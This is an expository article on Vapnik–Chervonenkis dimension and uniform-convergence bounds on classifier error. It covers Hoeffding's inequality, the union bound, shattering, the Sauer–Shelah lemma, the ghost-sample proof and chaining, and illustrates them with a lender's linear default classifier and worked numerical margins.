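# VC dimension and the √(d/n) bound on classifier error

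## Why does accuracy on the training data mislead?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a whole number that measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as spam and not spam, or borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will default. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) introduced the idea, which became a foundation of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to past examples will work on new ones. The best-known result is that if a set of classifiers has finite VC dimension d, each classifier's error rate on a sample of n random labelled examples differs from its error rate on new cases by at most order √(d/n).

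People need a bound on classifier error because a classifier is usually more accurate on the data used to build it than on new data. The gap depends on how many classifiers the builder could choose from.

### The set-up

A lender wants to predict default from 10 numbers about each applicant, such as income, age and existing debt. It has records of n past loans, each with the 10 numbers, called features, and the outcome, called the label. The theory makes the strong assumption that past loans and future applicants are all drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution over features and labels. The distribution can be unknown and have any shape, and two applicants with identical features may have different outcomes. If the economy changes or the lender starts to seek a different kind of customer, the assumption fails and the guarantees below no longer apply.

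Before looking at the records, the lender chooses a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers from which the learning method picks one. The running example is the class of linear classifiers on 10 features. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the ten products and a constant, and predicts default when the total is above zero. It has 11 adjustable numbers, the ten weights and the constant.

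The training error of a classifier is the share of the n training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it is wrong on a new example from the same source. Accuracy is one minus error. The lender can compute the training error but cares about the true error, and the gap is the difference between the two. The best-in-class error, L*, is the lowest true error of any classifier in H, and the excess error is the true error of the chosen classifier minus L*. The Bayes error is the lowest true error that any classifier could have, in H or not, so it is no higher than L*. It depends on the noise in the labels.

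Suppose, for illustration, that no rule of any kind can get below 12% error on these applicants and the best linear rule gets 18%. The lender's chosen rule is wrong on 16% of the training loans and 21% of new ones. The Bayes error is 0.12, L* is 0.18, the gap is 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05, and the excess error is 0.21 − 0.18 = 0.03.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a classifier in H with the lowest training error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show how badly this can go when H contains too much. In their example, a newcomer to an island learns to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. One possible rule stores every papaya in the training data, repeats the stored label if an identical papaya turns up, and otherwise answers "not tasty". Its training error is zero, so ERM may well pick it if H contains it. But colour and softness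 vary continuously, so a new papaya practically never matches a stored one exactly, and the rule calls practically every new papaya bad. If half of them are tasty, its true error is 1/2.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

There is one case in which error on the sample is trustworthy. Suppose someone hands the lender a finished classifier, built without any contact with the n loans. Each loan then works like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the average of n such tosses. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far an average of this kind can stray from its expected value:

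P(gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here ε is the tolerated gap, in either direction. The inequality holds for every n and whatever the true error happens to be. To get a margin out of it, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails, and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69 and the margin is about 0.043. If a classifier errs on 16% of the 1,000 loans, its true error is therefore between roughly 11.7% and 20.3%, with 95% confidence.

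The 95% is a probability over the random draw of the training sample. As Zhu (2019) describes it in *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, a few of the possible training sets are "bad" for any given classifier because they make it look much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of drawing one of them.

Halving ε takes four times as many examples. A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives roughly 15,000 because it guards against error in one direction only. It also gives 10,000, from the usual bell-curve approximation. So a guarantee that holds at every sample size takes less than twice as many examples as the approximation.

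### Choosing by looking

Hoeffding's inequality holds only if the classifier does not depend on the sample. *Is Learning Feasible?* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) distinguishes verification, which checks one given rule, from learning, which chooses among many. ERM searches the class for the lowest training error, and a low training error is due partly to the quality of the classifier and partly to chance.

Coin tosses illustrate the problem. A fair coin tossed ten times gives ten heads about 0.1% of the time. If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, the chance that at least one gives ten heads is a little over 60%, even though that coin is no different from the others.

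Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer by coin toss and are all scored on the same 100 examples. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scorer will look about 66% accurate but will be wrong on half of all new cases. Hoeffding's margin for a single classifier and 100 examples is 0.136, so one coin-tossing classifier should hardly ever score above 63.6%, but among 1,000 of them, at least one does so about 96% of the time.

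de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, work out how this bias depends on the number of examples. When K equally good models face the same n examples, the winner's expected surplus of correct answers grows as √n, so its surplus in accuracy shrinks as 1/√n. With 400 examples the best of the 1,000 coin-flippers looks 58% accurate, and with 10,000 it looks 51.6% accurate. They also prove that a tie is the worst case. If the models differ in quality, the winner's score exceeds the true accuracy of the best model by no more than it would among equals.

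Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in current systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and the system keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's score overstated its accuracy on the other questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256, it overstated it by 1 to 5 points. The 1/√n rule predicts that the gap should shrink to a quarter, which is about what happened, but the comparison is loose because these loops reuse the same questions every round and the rewrites resemble one another. With 16 questions, two published tools for optimising instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2, overstated their gains by 26 and 7 points.

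Public rankings have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A company free to publish only the better score would have gained 17 points from noise alone. The researchers also counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. They could not see those variants' scores, and variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them may have been real.

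### The repair for a finite class

One way around this problem is to consider the gap between training error and true error for every classifier in the class, not just the chosen one. The largest of these gaps is the uniform gap. If it is small, how the lender chose no longer matters, because every classifier it could have chosen has a training error near its true error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out to solve this problem. Bernoulli's theorem covers the frequency of one event, and they wanted the frequencies of a whole class of events to approach their probabilities together, on a single sample. They noted that this can fail even in very simple examples. When it does hold, the class has the property of uniform convergence.

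For a finite class the proof is short. Write |H| for the number of classifiers in H. For each of them, the probability of drawing a sample on which its gap exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The uniform gap exceeds ε only if the sample is bad for at least one classifier. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Adding up |H| equal terms gives

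P(uniform gap > ε) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2nε²)

and solving for ε as before gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

uniform gap ≤ √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n))

At δ = 0.05 the formula yields these margins:

| Examples (n) | 1 classifier | 1,000 classifiers | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.230 | 0.296 | 0.349 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.035 |

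The margin depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With 1,000 examples, going from a thousand classifiers to a million widens the margin from 0.073 to 0.094. This is because the probability of a bad sample falls exponentially as n grows, so a modest number of extra examples offsets a large increase in the number of classifiers. To keep the uniform gap under 0.05, a class of 1,000 needs about 2,120 examples and a class of a million needs about 3,500. Every further thousandfold increase in class size requires about 1,380 more.

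At n = 100, the bound allows the coin-flippers 23 percentage points of luck, and the best of the 1,000 typically has 16. The union bound does not require the classifiers to be independent, but it counts overlaps between their bad samples more than once. If two classifiers agree on nearly every applicant, they have nearly the same bad samples, but the union bound adds the full probability of each set.

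Zhu gives an example in which the result is valid but weak. The examples are 56 US presidential elections, and the class is the country's 3,100 or so counties, each treated as a classifier that predicts the national winner by its own vote. Suppose someone searches the list and finds a county that has been right every time. Under the one-sided version of the bound, we can be 95% confident that this county's true error is at most 0.31. This assumes that elections are independent draws from one unchanging source, which Zhu admits is a great simplification.

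A small uniform gap also guarantees that ERM chooses a classifier nearly as good as the best in the class. If no classifier's gap exceeds ε, the chosen classifier's true error is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best classifier in the class, which is at most L* + ε. The chosen classifier's true error is therefore at most L* + 2ε, so its excess error is at most 2ε. For 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.146. The argument holds in the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about L*. In the realisable setting, some classifier in H makes no errors, so L* is zero.

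### A class with infinitely many members

This formula gives no useful bound for the lender's linear classifiers. Each of the 11 adjustable numbers can take any real value, so H is infinite, and so is the logarithm.

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and *Understanding Machine Learning* describes how to use this to treat the class of classifiers as finite. With 64 bits per number, there are at most 2^704 linear classifiers on 10 features. For 1,000 loans the formula then gives a margin of 0.50, which is useless, and it takes about 100,000 loans to bring the margin down to 0.05. The margin also depends on the number of bits, which should be irrelevant. Storing the same weights in 32 bits lowers the margin at 1,000 loans to 0.35, though the classifiers behave almost exactly as before.

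A class with infinitely many rules can still be learnable. For example, take the rules that look at a single number and answer "yes" whenever it falls below some threshold. There are infinitely many of these, but if one of them makes no errors, 74 examples are enough for ERM to find, with 95% confidence, a threshold whose true error is at most 0.05. The rules that memorise papayas also form an infinite class, but no number of examples guarantees that ERM will find one with low true error. The two classes differ in how many distinct sets of answers they can give on a sample. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no answers on the data, while the memorising rules can reproduce any labels the data have. The union bound should therefore use the number of distinct sets of answers instead of the number of classifiers, and the VC dimension is based on that number.

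## What does the VC dimension measure?

We can count the distinct sets of answers by running every classifier in the class on the same n applicants. Each classifier answers yes (will default) or no for each applicant, and its string of n answers is called a labelling. There are 2ⁿ possible labellings, so even an infinite class produces at most that many. Two classifiers with the same labelling make the same mistakes on these applicants, so they have the same training error.

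The number of labellings depends on the points as well as on the class, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis defined their growth function as the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any n points.

A class shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2ⁿ labellings of that set. Its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. A class that shatters a set also shatters every subset of it, so the growth function equals 2ⁿ when n ≤ d and is smaller when n > d.

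To show that the VC dimension is at least d, it is enough to find one set of d points that the class shatters, even if it cannot shatter other sets of d points. To show that the VC dimension is at most d, one has to prove that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points.

The lender's linear classifiers have d = 11, as shown below. This means there are sets of 11 applicants for which some linear rule fits each possible pattern of defaults. If the lender trains on such a set, it learns nothing from a training error of zero, because it would get the same result if coin tosses had decided who defaulted. *Understanding Machine Learning* puts it this way: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." For any 12 applicants, there is at least one pattern of defaults that no linear rule can fit.

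### Worked examples

A threshold rule on a line labels every point below its threshold yes and every point above it no. These rules can give a single point either label, but no such rule can label the smaller of two points no and the larger yes, so d = 1. On n distinct points, the threshold can fall in n + 1 places, which gives n + 1 labellings. If the class also contains the rules that label points above a threshold yes, it shatters two points and d rises to 2.

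**Intervals.** Each rule answers yes inside an interval and no outside it. An interval can cover neither of two points, either one alone, or both. With three points, an interval that covers the outer two must also cover the middle one, so the labelling yes, no, yes is impossible and d = 2. The growth function is 1 + n(n + 1)/2. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) shows that d is 2s if each rule may use up to s separate intervals. Such a rule cannot produce the labelling that alternates between yes and no along 2s + 1 points, starting with yes.

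A linear classifier on two features draws a straight line and labels points yes on one side and no on the other. Take three points that form a triangle. A line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and either side can be the yes side, so all eight labellings are possible. Three points in a row allow only six, because the middle point cannot differ from both of its neighbours. But d is still at least 3, because one set of three points that allows all eight labellings is enough.

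Radon's theorem shows that lines cannot produce every labelling of four points. It states that any four points in the plane split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, where a group's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains it. Unless three of the points lie in a row, either one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Suppose a line had one group on its yes side and the other on its no side. Each side of a line is convex, so it would contain the whole hull of its group, and the point where the hulls meet would be on both sides at once. This is impossible, so d = 3. *Introduction to VC dimension* (Bloch, 2020) counts the labellings that lines can produce on four points. Lines produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings, 12 if exactly three of the points are in a row, and 8 if all four are,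 because the answer can change at most once along the row.

**Linear classifiers on k features.** The VC dimension is d = k + 1. The class shatters, for example, a set of k + 1 applicants in which one has all features equal to zero and each of the others has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest zero. For any choice of yes and no answers, the constant is +½ if the all-zero applicant should get a yes and −½ if not. Each weight is +1 if the applicant who has that feature should get a yes and −1 if not. That applicant's score is the weight plus the constant, which has the same sign as the weight, so every applicant gets the right answer.

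For the upper limit, any k + 2 applicants can be written as vectors by adding a 1 to the end of each one's list of features. These k + 2 vectors have only k + 1 coordinates each, so there are multipliers, not all zero, that make the vectors add up to zero. Because every vector ends in 1, the multipliers also sum to zero, so some are positive and some are negative. A linear classifier's total (the weighted features plus the constant) is a linear function of these vectors, so multiplying each applicant's total by that applicant's multiplier and adding the results gives zero for every linear classifier. Suppose a linear classifier said yes to the applicants with positive multipliers and no to the rest. A yes needs a total above zero and a no needs a total of zero or less, so the sum would have to be positive. No linear classifier can therefore produce that labelling, and d is at most k + 1.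 With the lender's 10 features, d = 11.

**Convex sets.** Each rule answers yes inside some convex region of the plane. Given n points on a circle, any subset can be the yes points, because the polygon with that subset as its corners is convex and contains none of the others. The class therefore shatters sets of every size, so d is infinite.

The VC dimension does not depend on where data are likely to fall, and few real data sets lie on a circle. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, for a given distribution, uniform convergence holds exactly when the average of log₂(number of labellings on n random points), divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. Convex sets meet this condition if the points are spread evenly over a square and fail it if they are spread evenly around a circle. The lender does not know its distribution, so it needs a finite d to be sure of uniform convergence.

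### Parameters and class size

In the examples with finite d, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, which is one for a threshold, two for an interval, and 11 for the lender's rules. This is common but not always true.

The rules that answer yes when sin(tx) is positive have only one adjustable number, t, but their VC dimension is infinite. For any finite number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some t produces each possible labelling. That t is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point is labelled no, 100 if the second is, 1,000 if the third is, and so on. For the labelling yes, no, yes, t is 101π. The three values of tx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive, as required.

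The recipe works for any number of points. At any given point, the amounts added for later points are whole multiples of 2π, so they don't change the sine. The amount added for the point itself shifts the angle by π, which flips the sign. Everything else adds up to less than π/9, too little to change the sign. In effect, the digits of t store the labels. The sine rules still fail on some small sets. For example, no value of t gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the answers yes, yes, no, yes. But d is infinite because it requires only one shattered set of each size.

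Extra parameters can also leave d unchanged. If the lender records both monthly and annual income as features, it has 12 adjustable numbers, but d is still 11 because any weight on annual income can be replaced by a weight on monthly income. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the general rule for classifiers that output yes where some function is positive. If adding two of these functions, or multiplying one by a constant, always gives another function in the family, then d is the dimension of the family, the number of functions needed to build all the others. If the lender adds the squares and pairwise products of its ten original features, it needs 1 + 10 + 10 + 45 = 66 functions, so d = 66.

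A finite class H has a VC dimension d of at most log₂|H|, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d different classifiers. Zhu's class of 3,100 counties therefore has a VC dimension of at most 11, no more than that of the lender's infinite class. Some classes reach this limit. If the ten features were all yes/no answers, there would be 1,024 possible applicants and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and the class of all these rules would have d = 1,024. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives the general formula for any number of yes/no features.

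More often, log₂|H| is far larger than d. Thresholds restricted to a million possible positions have log₂|H| of about 20 but d = 1. Linear rules on ten yes/no features number between 2⁴⁵ and 2¹⁰⁰, according to a count that Blumer and colleagues cite, yet d is at most 11. With 64-bit weights, a computer can represent up to 2⁷⁰⁴ of the lender's rules, but all are linear classifiers, so d is at most 11 whatever the number of bits.

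### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The VC dimension marks the point at which the growth function first falls below 2ⁿ. By itself, that does not say how far below. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that the growth function falls a very long way. If a class has finite VC dimension d, then on any n points it produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

labellings, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For n > d + 1 this sum is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. For fixed d, that is a polynomial in n. So the growth function is either 2ⁿ for every n or no more than a polynomial, and nothing in between, such as 2^√n, is possible.

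With d = 3 and n = 100, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

*Understanding Machine Learning* proves the lemma from a stronger claim, that any collection of labellings of n points shatters at least as many subsets of those points as it contains labellings. The empty set counts as shattered. If the VC dimension is d, every shattered subset has at most d points. The sum above counts all subsets of that size or smaller, so it is an upper bound on the number of labellings.

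The proof of the claim is by induction on n. For a single point, one labelling shatters the empty set, and two labellings shatter the empty set and the point. For n points, let x be one of them. Let A be the collection of labellings that appear on the other n − 1 points, and let B be the members of A that appear with both a yes and a no on x. The original collection has |A| + |B| labellings, because each member of B extends to two of them and every other member of A extends to one.

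By the induction hypothesis, A shatters at least |A| subsets of the other points and B shatters at least |B|. The original collection shatters every subset that A shatters. If we add x to any subset that B shatters, the original collection shatters the enlarged subset too, because every labelling of the smaller one occurs with both answers on x. Only the enlarged subsets contain x, so no subset is counted twice. The original collection therefore shatters at least |A| + |B| subsets, which proves the claim.

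The table compares the lemma's bound with the exact growth function at n = 100. Linear classifiers on k features produce at most 2[C(n−1,0) + … + C(n−1,k)] labellings of n points. The table's exact counts for these classifiers use this formula, which comes from Thomas Cover's work in the 1960s.

| Class | Adjustable numbers | d | Most labellings of 100 points | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
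| Thresholds | 1 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 | 5,051 | 5,051 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 | 3 | 9,902 | 166,751 |
| Linear, 10 features | 11 | 11 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Sign of sin(tx) | 1 | infinite | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | none |

Thresholds and intervals meet the limit in Sauer's lemma exactly, so nobody can improve the lemma without knowing more about the class than its VC dimension. For lines separating 100 points in the plane, the limit is about 17 times the actual number of labelings.

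The lemma limits the lender's linear rules to about 2⁸⁴ labellings of 1,000 loans, compared with 2⁷⁰⁴ classifiers in the 64-bit count. The derivation of the √(d/n) bound replaces |H| in the finite-class formula with the growth function.

### Where the idea came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) proved results that they had drafted by July 1966 and announced in a three-page note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events to their probabilities* (1968). The note gave the combinatorial result without proof. According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), it defined the growth function and already mentioned learning algorithms, but did not yet spell out the VC dimension.

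Norbert Sauer, a mathematician in Calgary, also proved the lemma, within a few weeks of hearing the question from Paul Erdős, and published it in 1972. Shelah (1972) stated it in a paper on mathematical logic, *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories*, as a result that he and Micha Perles had proved, and added that Sauer had proved it "later and independently". Bottou suspects that the 1968 note, or a review of it by the mathematician Richard Dudley, prompted Erdős's question, though he grants that this cannot be established.

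Sauer's limit is tighter than the one proved in 1971, which has one more term in its sum. For d = 3 and n = 100, Sauer's limit is 166,751 and the 1971 limit is about 4.1 million. According to *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, a page on Bottou's website, the difference has minimal impact on learning theory.

In 1989 Blumer and colleagues connected the VC dimension to a definition of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had proposed a few years earlier. In their version, a class is learnable if, for any ε and δ, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every distribution of cases and whichever classifier in the class is the true rule. They proved that, apart from trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is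 finite.

An infinite VC dimension rules out learning. Suppose the class shatters a set of 2n points and new cases come from this set with equal probability. After n examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points. Every labelling of the unseen points fits some classifier that agrees with the examples, so the learner cannot infer anything about them from the examples. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen points, so its average error is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 when some classifier in the class supplies the true labels. If d is infinite, this argument works for every n, so no number of examples is enough.

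A class with infinite VC dimension can still be useful in practice. Blumer and colleagues give the example of the class of all convex polygons, which has infinite VC dimension. Limiting the number of sides makes the VC dimension finite, and an efficient method can learn a convex polygon if the number of examples can grow with its number of sides.

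## How does a finite VC dimension give a gap of order √(d/n)?

The finite-class formula adds up one term for each classifier. The lender's linear rules are infinite in number but produce at most about 2⁸⁴ labellings of 1,000 loans. We can't simply replace |H| with 2⁸⁴ in the formula, for two reasons. First, classifiers that label the training loans identically have the same training error, but their true errors can differ because they may disagree about applicants outside the sample, so one labelling can correspond to many different gaps. Second, the list of labellings depends on which loans the lender drew, and Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a classifier chosen without looking at those loans.

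Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof avoids both problems. It compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample, so that only finitely many points matter. It then holds those points fixed and treats only their division into two samples as random. The version below follows the Georgia Tech lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization*, except for the opening step, which uses the 1971 paper's argument.

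### The ghost sample

The proof uses a second, imaginary sample of n loans from the same source, called the ghost sample. A classifier's error rate on this sample is its ghost error.

Suppose the training sample is bad, meaning that at least one classifier has a gap larger than ε, and pick one such classifier. The choice depends only on the training sample, so the ghost sample is fresh data for this classifier. Its ghost error is an average of n independent values, each 0 or 1. This average has mean equal to the true error and variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the ghost error differs from the true error by more than ε/2 with probability at most its variance divided by (ε/2)². This is at most 1/(nε²), which is no more than 1/2 once n ≥ 2/ε².

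So at least half of the time the ghost error is within ε/2 of the true error. The training error is more than ε away from the true error, so the training error and the ghost error must differ by more than ε/2. This gives

P(uniform gap > ε) ≤ 2 × P(for some classifier, training error and ghost error differ by more than ε/2)

The right-hand side no longer contains the true error. The condition n ≥ 2/ε² does not restrict the result, because for smaller n the final bound is above 1 and holds trivially.

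### Splitting the pool at random

We can now pool the 2n loans. They all come independently from the same source, so every ordering of them is equally likely. Given the contents of the pool, every set of n loans is therefore equally likely to be the training sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis express this by averaging over all (2n)! orderings. It is enough to show that few of the possible splits are bad, whatever the pool contains.

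The pool fixes the outcomes of the loans as well as their features, so a classifier's labelling of the pool determines which loans it gets wrong, and therefore its training error and ghost error under every possible split. The infinite class produces at most m(2n) patterns of mistakes on the pool, where m(2n) is the growth function at 2n points. These patterns are fixed before the split, so the union bound applies with m(2n) terms.

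Consider one pattern, in which a classifier is wrong on 360 of the 2,000 loans in a pool. A random split into halves puts about 180 mistakes in each. For the two error rates to differ by more than 0.05, one half must get at least 206 mistakes and the other at most 154, which happens in about 0.3% of splits.

For a general bound, note that the two halves lie equally far from the pool's average error, on opposite sides. If they differ by more than ε/2, the training half is more than ε/4 from the average. Hoeffding proved that his inequality also holds for draws without replacement from a fixed pool, so the probability of this is at most

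2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²) = 2 exp(−nε²/8)

The 1971 paper has the same estimate but leaves out the derivation, which it describes as "a simple but long computation". For the pool of 2,000 loans, where n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.57, while the actual probability is about 0.003. The bound is loose because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover patterns with any number of mistakes and doesn't account for the fact that draws without replacement vary less than independent ones.

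Multiplying the three factors gives the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis:

P(uniform gap > ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

The result depends on a race between the growth function and the exponential. If d is infinite, m(2n) is 4ⁿ, which grows faster than the exponential shrinks, and the bound is useless at every n. If d is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits m(2n) to a polynomial, and the exponential wins. Since nothing lies between these two cases, finite d is exactly what the argument needs. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and using m(2n) ≤ (2en/d)^d gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

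uniform gap ≤ √((8/n)(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)))

For large n this is of order √(d ln(n/d)/n), which is the promised rate except for the logarithm.

The proof can use the average number of labellings instead of the maximum, because the union bound counts only the labellings of the pool that the lender actually drew. *Vapnik-Chevronenkis Theory* (Scott, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) applies this to the class of convex sets in the plane, whose VC dimension is infinite. If the points come from a bounded region and their probability density has an upper limit, the average number of labellings is at most exp(c√n) for some constant c. ERM's excess error then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). At that rate, cutting the margin to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many examples, compared with 100 times as many at the √(1/n) rate.

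### The textbook bound in numbers

Many textbooks use the simpler limit m(2n) ≤ (2n)^d + 1, as does Chan (2020), in *Sample and Model Complexity*. The bound is then

uniform gap ≤ √((8/n) ln(4((2n)^d + 1)/δ))

For d = 1 and 90% confidence, Chan calculates a margin of 0.848 with 100 examples and 0.301 with 1,000. He calls the first margin "close to useless".

The lender has d = 11 and wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 loans, ln(20,000) is 9.90, and 11 times that is 108.9. The confidence term, ln(4/0.05), adds 4.4, for a total of 113.3. Multiplying by 8/10,000 gives 0.0907, and the square root of that is the margin, 0.301. With 100,000 loans the margin is 0.105, and with a million it is 0.036. The confidence level affects the margin much less than the number of loans does. With 10,000 loans, lowering the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million raises the margin only from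 0.301 to 0.315.

These margins are wide, and a better count of the labellings would narrow them only a little. Thomas Cover's exact formula for linear classifiers lowers the margin at 10,000 loans from 0.301 to 0.267. The factor of 4 in front of m(2n) matters even less. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) reduces it to 3/2 in a version of the theorem that measures the gap relative to the size of the error, for the case where the true error exceeds the sample error. The same reduction in the textbook bound would lower the margin from 0.301 to 0.300. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (2026) uses a normal approximation to multiply the probability bound by a factor of order 1/(ε√n). At 10,000 loans and ε = 0.3, that factor is about 1/30, which lowers the logarithm in the margin formula by 3.4, from 113.

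The bound is loose mainly because of its exponent, nε²/8. Hoeffding's exponent for a single classifier fixed in advance is 2nε², which is 16 times larger, so the margin here is four times wider even before the proof counts any labellings. The proof halves ε when it brings in the ghost sample and again when it compares one half of the pooled sample with the pool average, and each halving divides the exponent by four.

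Mathematicians know the best possible constants for one family of events, "income is at most t" for every value of t. The uniform gap for this family is the largest distance between the distribution of incomes in the sample and the true distribution. These events produce 2n + 1 labellings of 2n points, so the textbook bound for 1,000 examples at 90% confidence is Chan's 0.301. In 1990 the statistician Pascal Massart proved that the probability of a uniform gap above ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), the same bound as for a single event. That gives 0.039, about an eighth of the textbook figure.

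### A larger ghost sample

The ghost sample does not need to be the same size as the training sample. Suppose it has n² examples. The ghost error is then within 0.71/n of the true error at least half of the time, so the proof gives up almost none of ε when it replaces one with the other. The ghost sample also makes up nearly all of the pool, so the pool average is nearly the same as the ghost error, and the other halving disappears too. Apart from corrections of order 1/n, the result is

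uniform gap ≤ √(ln(4m(n² + n)/δ) / (2n))

The 8 has become 1/2, but the proof now requires counting labellings of n² + n points instead of 2n, which roughly doubles the logarithm. Luc Devroye published a bound of this kind in 1982. For the lender, it gives a margin of 0.102 with 10,000 loans and 0.012 with a million, about a third of the textbook margins.

The difference matters when we compare the VC bound with the cruder method of counting the linear rules that a computer can store in 64-bit numbers. That count gives a margin of 0.157 with 10,000 loans and 0.050 with 100,000. The textbook bound gives 0.301 and 0.105, about twice as wide, so a lender who needed only a numerical margin would do better to count bits. A bound of Devroye's kind is tighter than the bit count until n reaches a few billion. Both VC bounds also hold for weights of any precision.

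### Removing the logarithm

The logarithm comes from the union bound, which adds the full failure probability of every labelling, even when two labellings differ on a single loan. Chaining instead bounds the differences between classifiers, so a small difference adds little to the total. According to *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026), the log-free bound combines Richard Dudley's chaining method (1978), David Haussler's count of how many classifiers it takes to approximate a whole class (1995), and Michel Talagrand's bounds on the largest of many random deviations (1994).

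**Random signs.** Chaining also begins with a ghost sample of n examples. Pair each training example with a ghost example and toss a fair coin to decide whether to swap them. A swap reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference between the two errors, and it leaves the overall distribution unchanged. From this it follows that the expected uniform gap is at most twice the Rademacher average,

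E max |(1/n)(σ₁ℓ₁ + … + σₙℓₙ)|

Here each σᵢ is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss, ℓᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets example i wrong and 0 if not, and the maximum is over all classifiers in H. The Rademacher average measures how strongly the best-matching classifier's mistakes correlate with these random signs.

Massart's lemma bounds this average for a finite set of lists. If M lists of n numbers each have a root-mean-square size of at most R, the expected value of their largest signed average is at most R√(2 ln M / n). A list of zeros and ones has R ≤ 1, and the class produces at most (en/d)^d such lists on n examples. Rebeschini's *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining* applies the lemma to all of them at once and gets √(2d ln(en/d)/n). The bound again contains a logarithm because this single step counts every labelling separately, however similar some of them are.

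A cover is a set of representative classifiers chosen so that every classifier in the class has a representative that disagrees with it on at most a fraction η of the n examples. Haussler proved that (C/η)^d representatives are enough, where C is a fixed constant. This number does not depend on n, although the number of labellings grows with n.

To see why, take N classifiers, any two of which disagree on more than a share η of the examples, and draw k = 2 ln N/η of the examples at random, rounding k up. The chance that a given pair agrees on all k is less than e^(−ηk), which is at most 1/N². There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so more than half of the time every pair disagrees on at least one of the k examples. Some set of k examples therefore gets N different labellings, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma N is at most about (ek/d)^d. Since k grows only with ln N, this limits N to a size that depends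 on d and η but not on the number of examples. If we choose as many such classifiers as possible, every other classifier disagrees with one of them on at most a share η of the examples, so they can serve as the representatives.

Zhang (2026) uses this argument in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* to get at most (5e/η)^(2d) representatives. The exponent is twice Haussler's, but that affects only the constant in the final bound. Rebeschini's version has an extra logarithm inside the brackets, but chaining still removes the logarithm in n.

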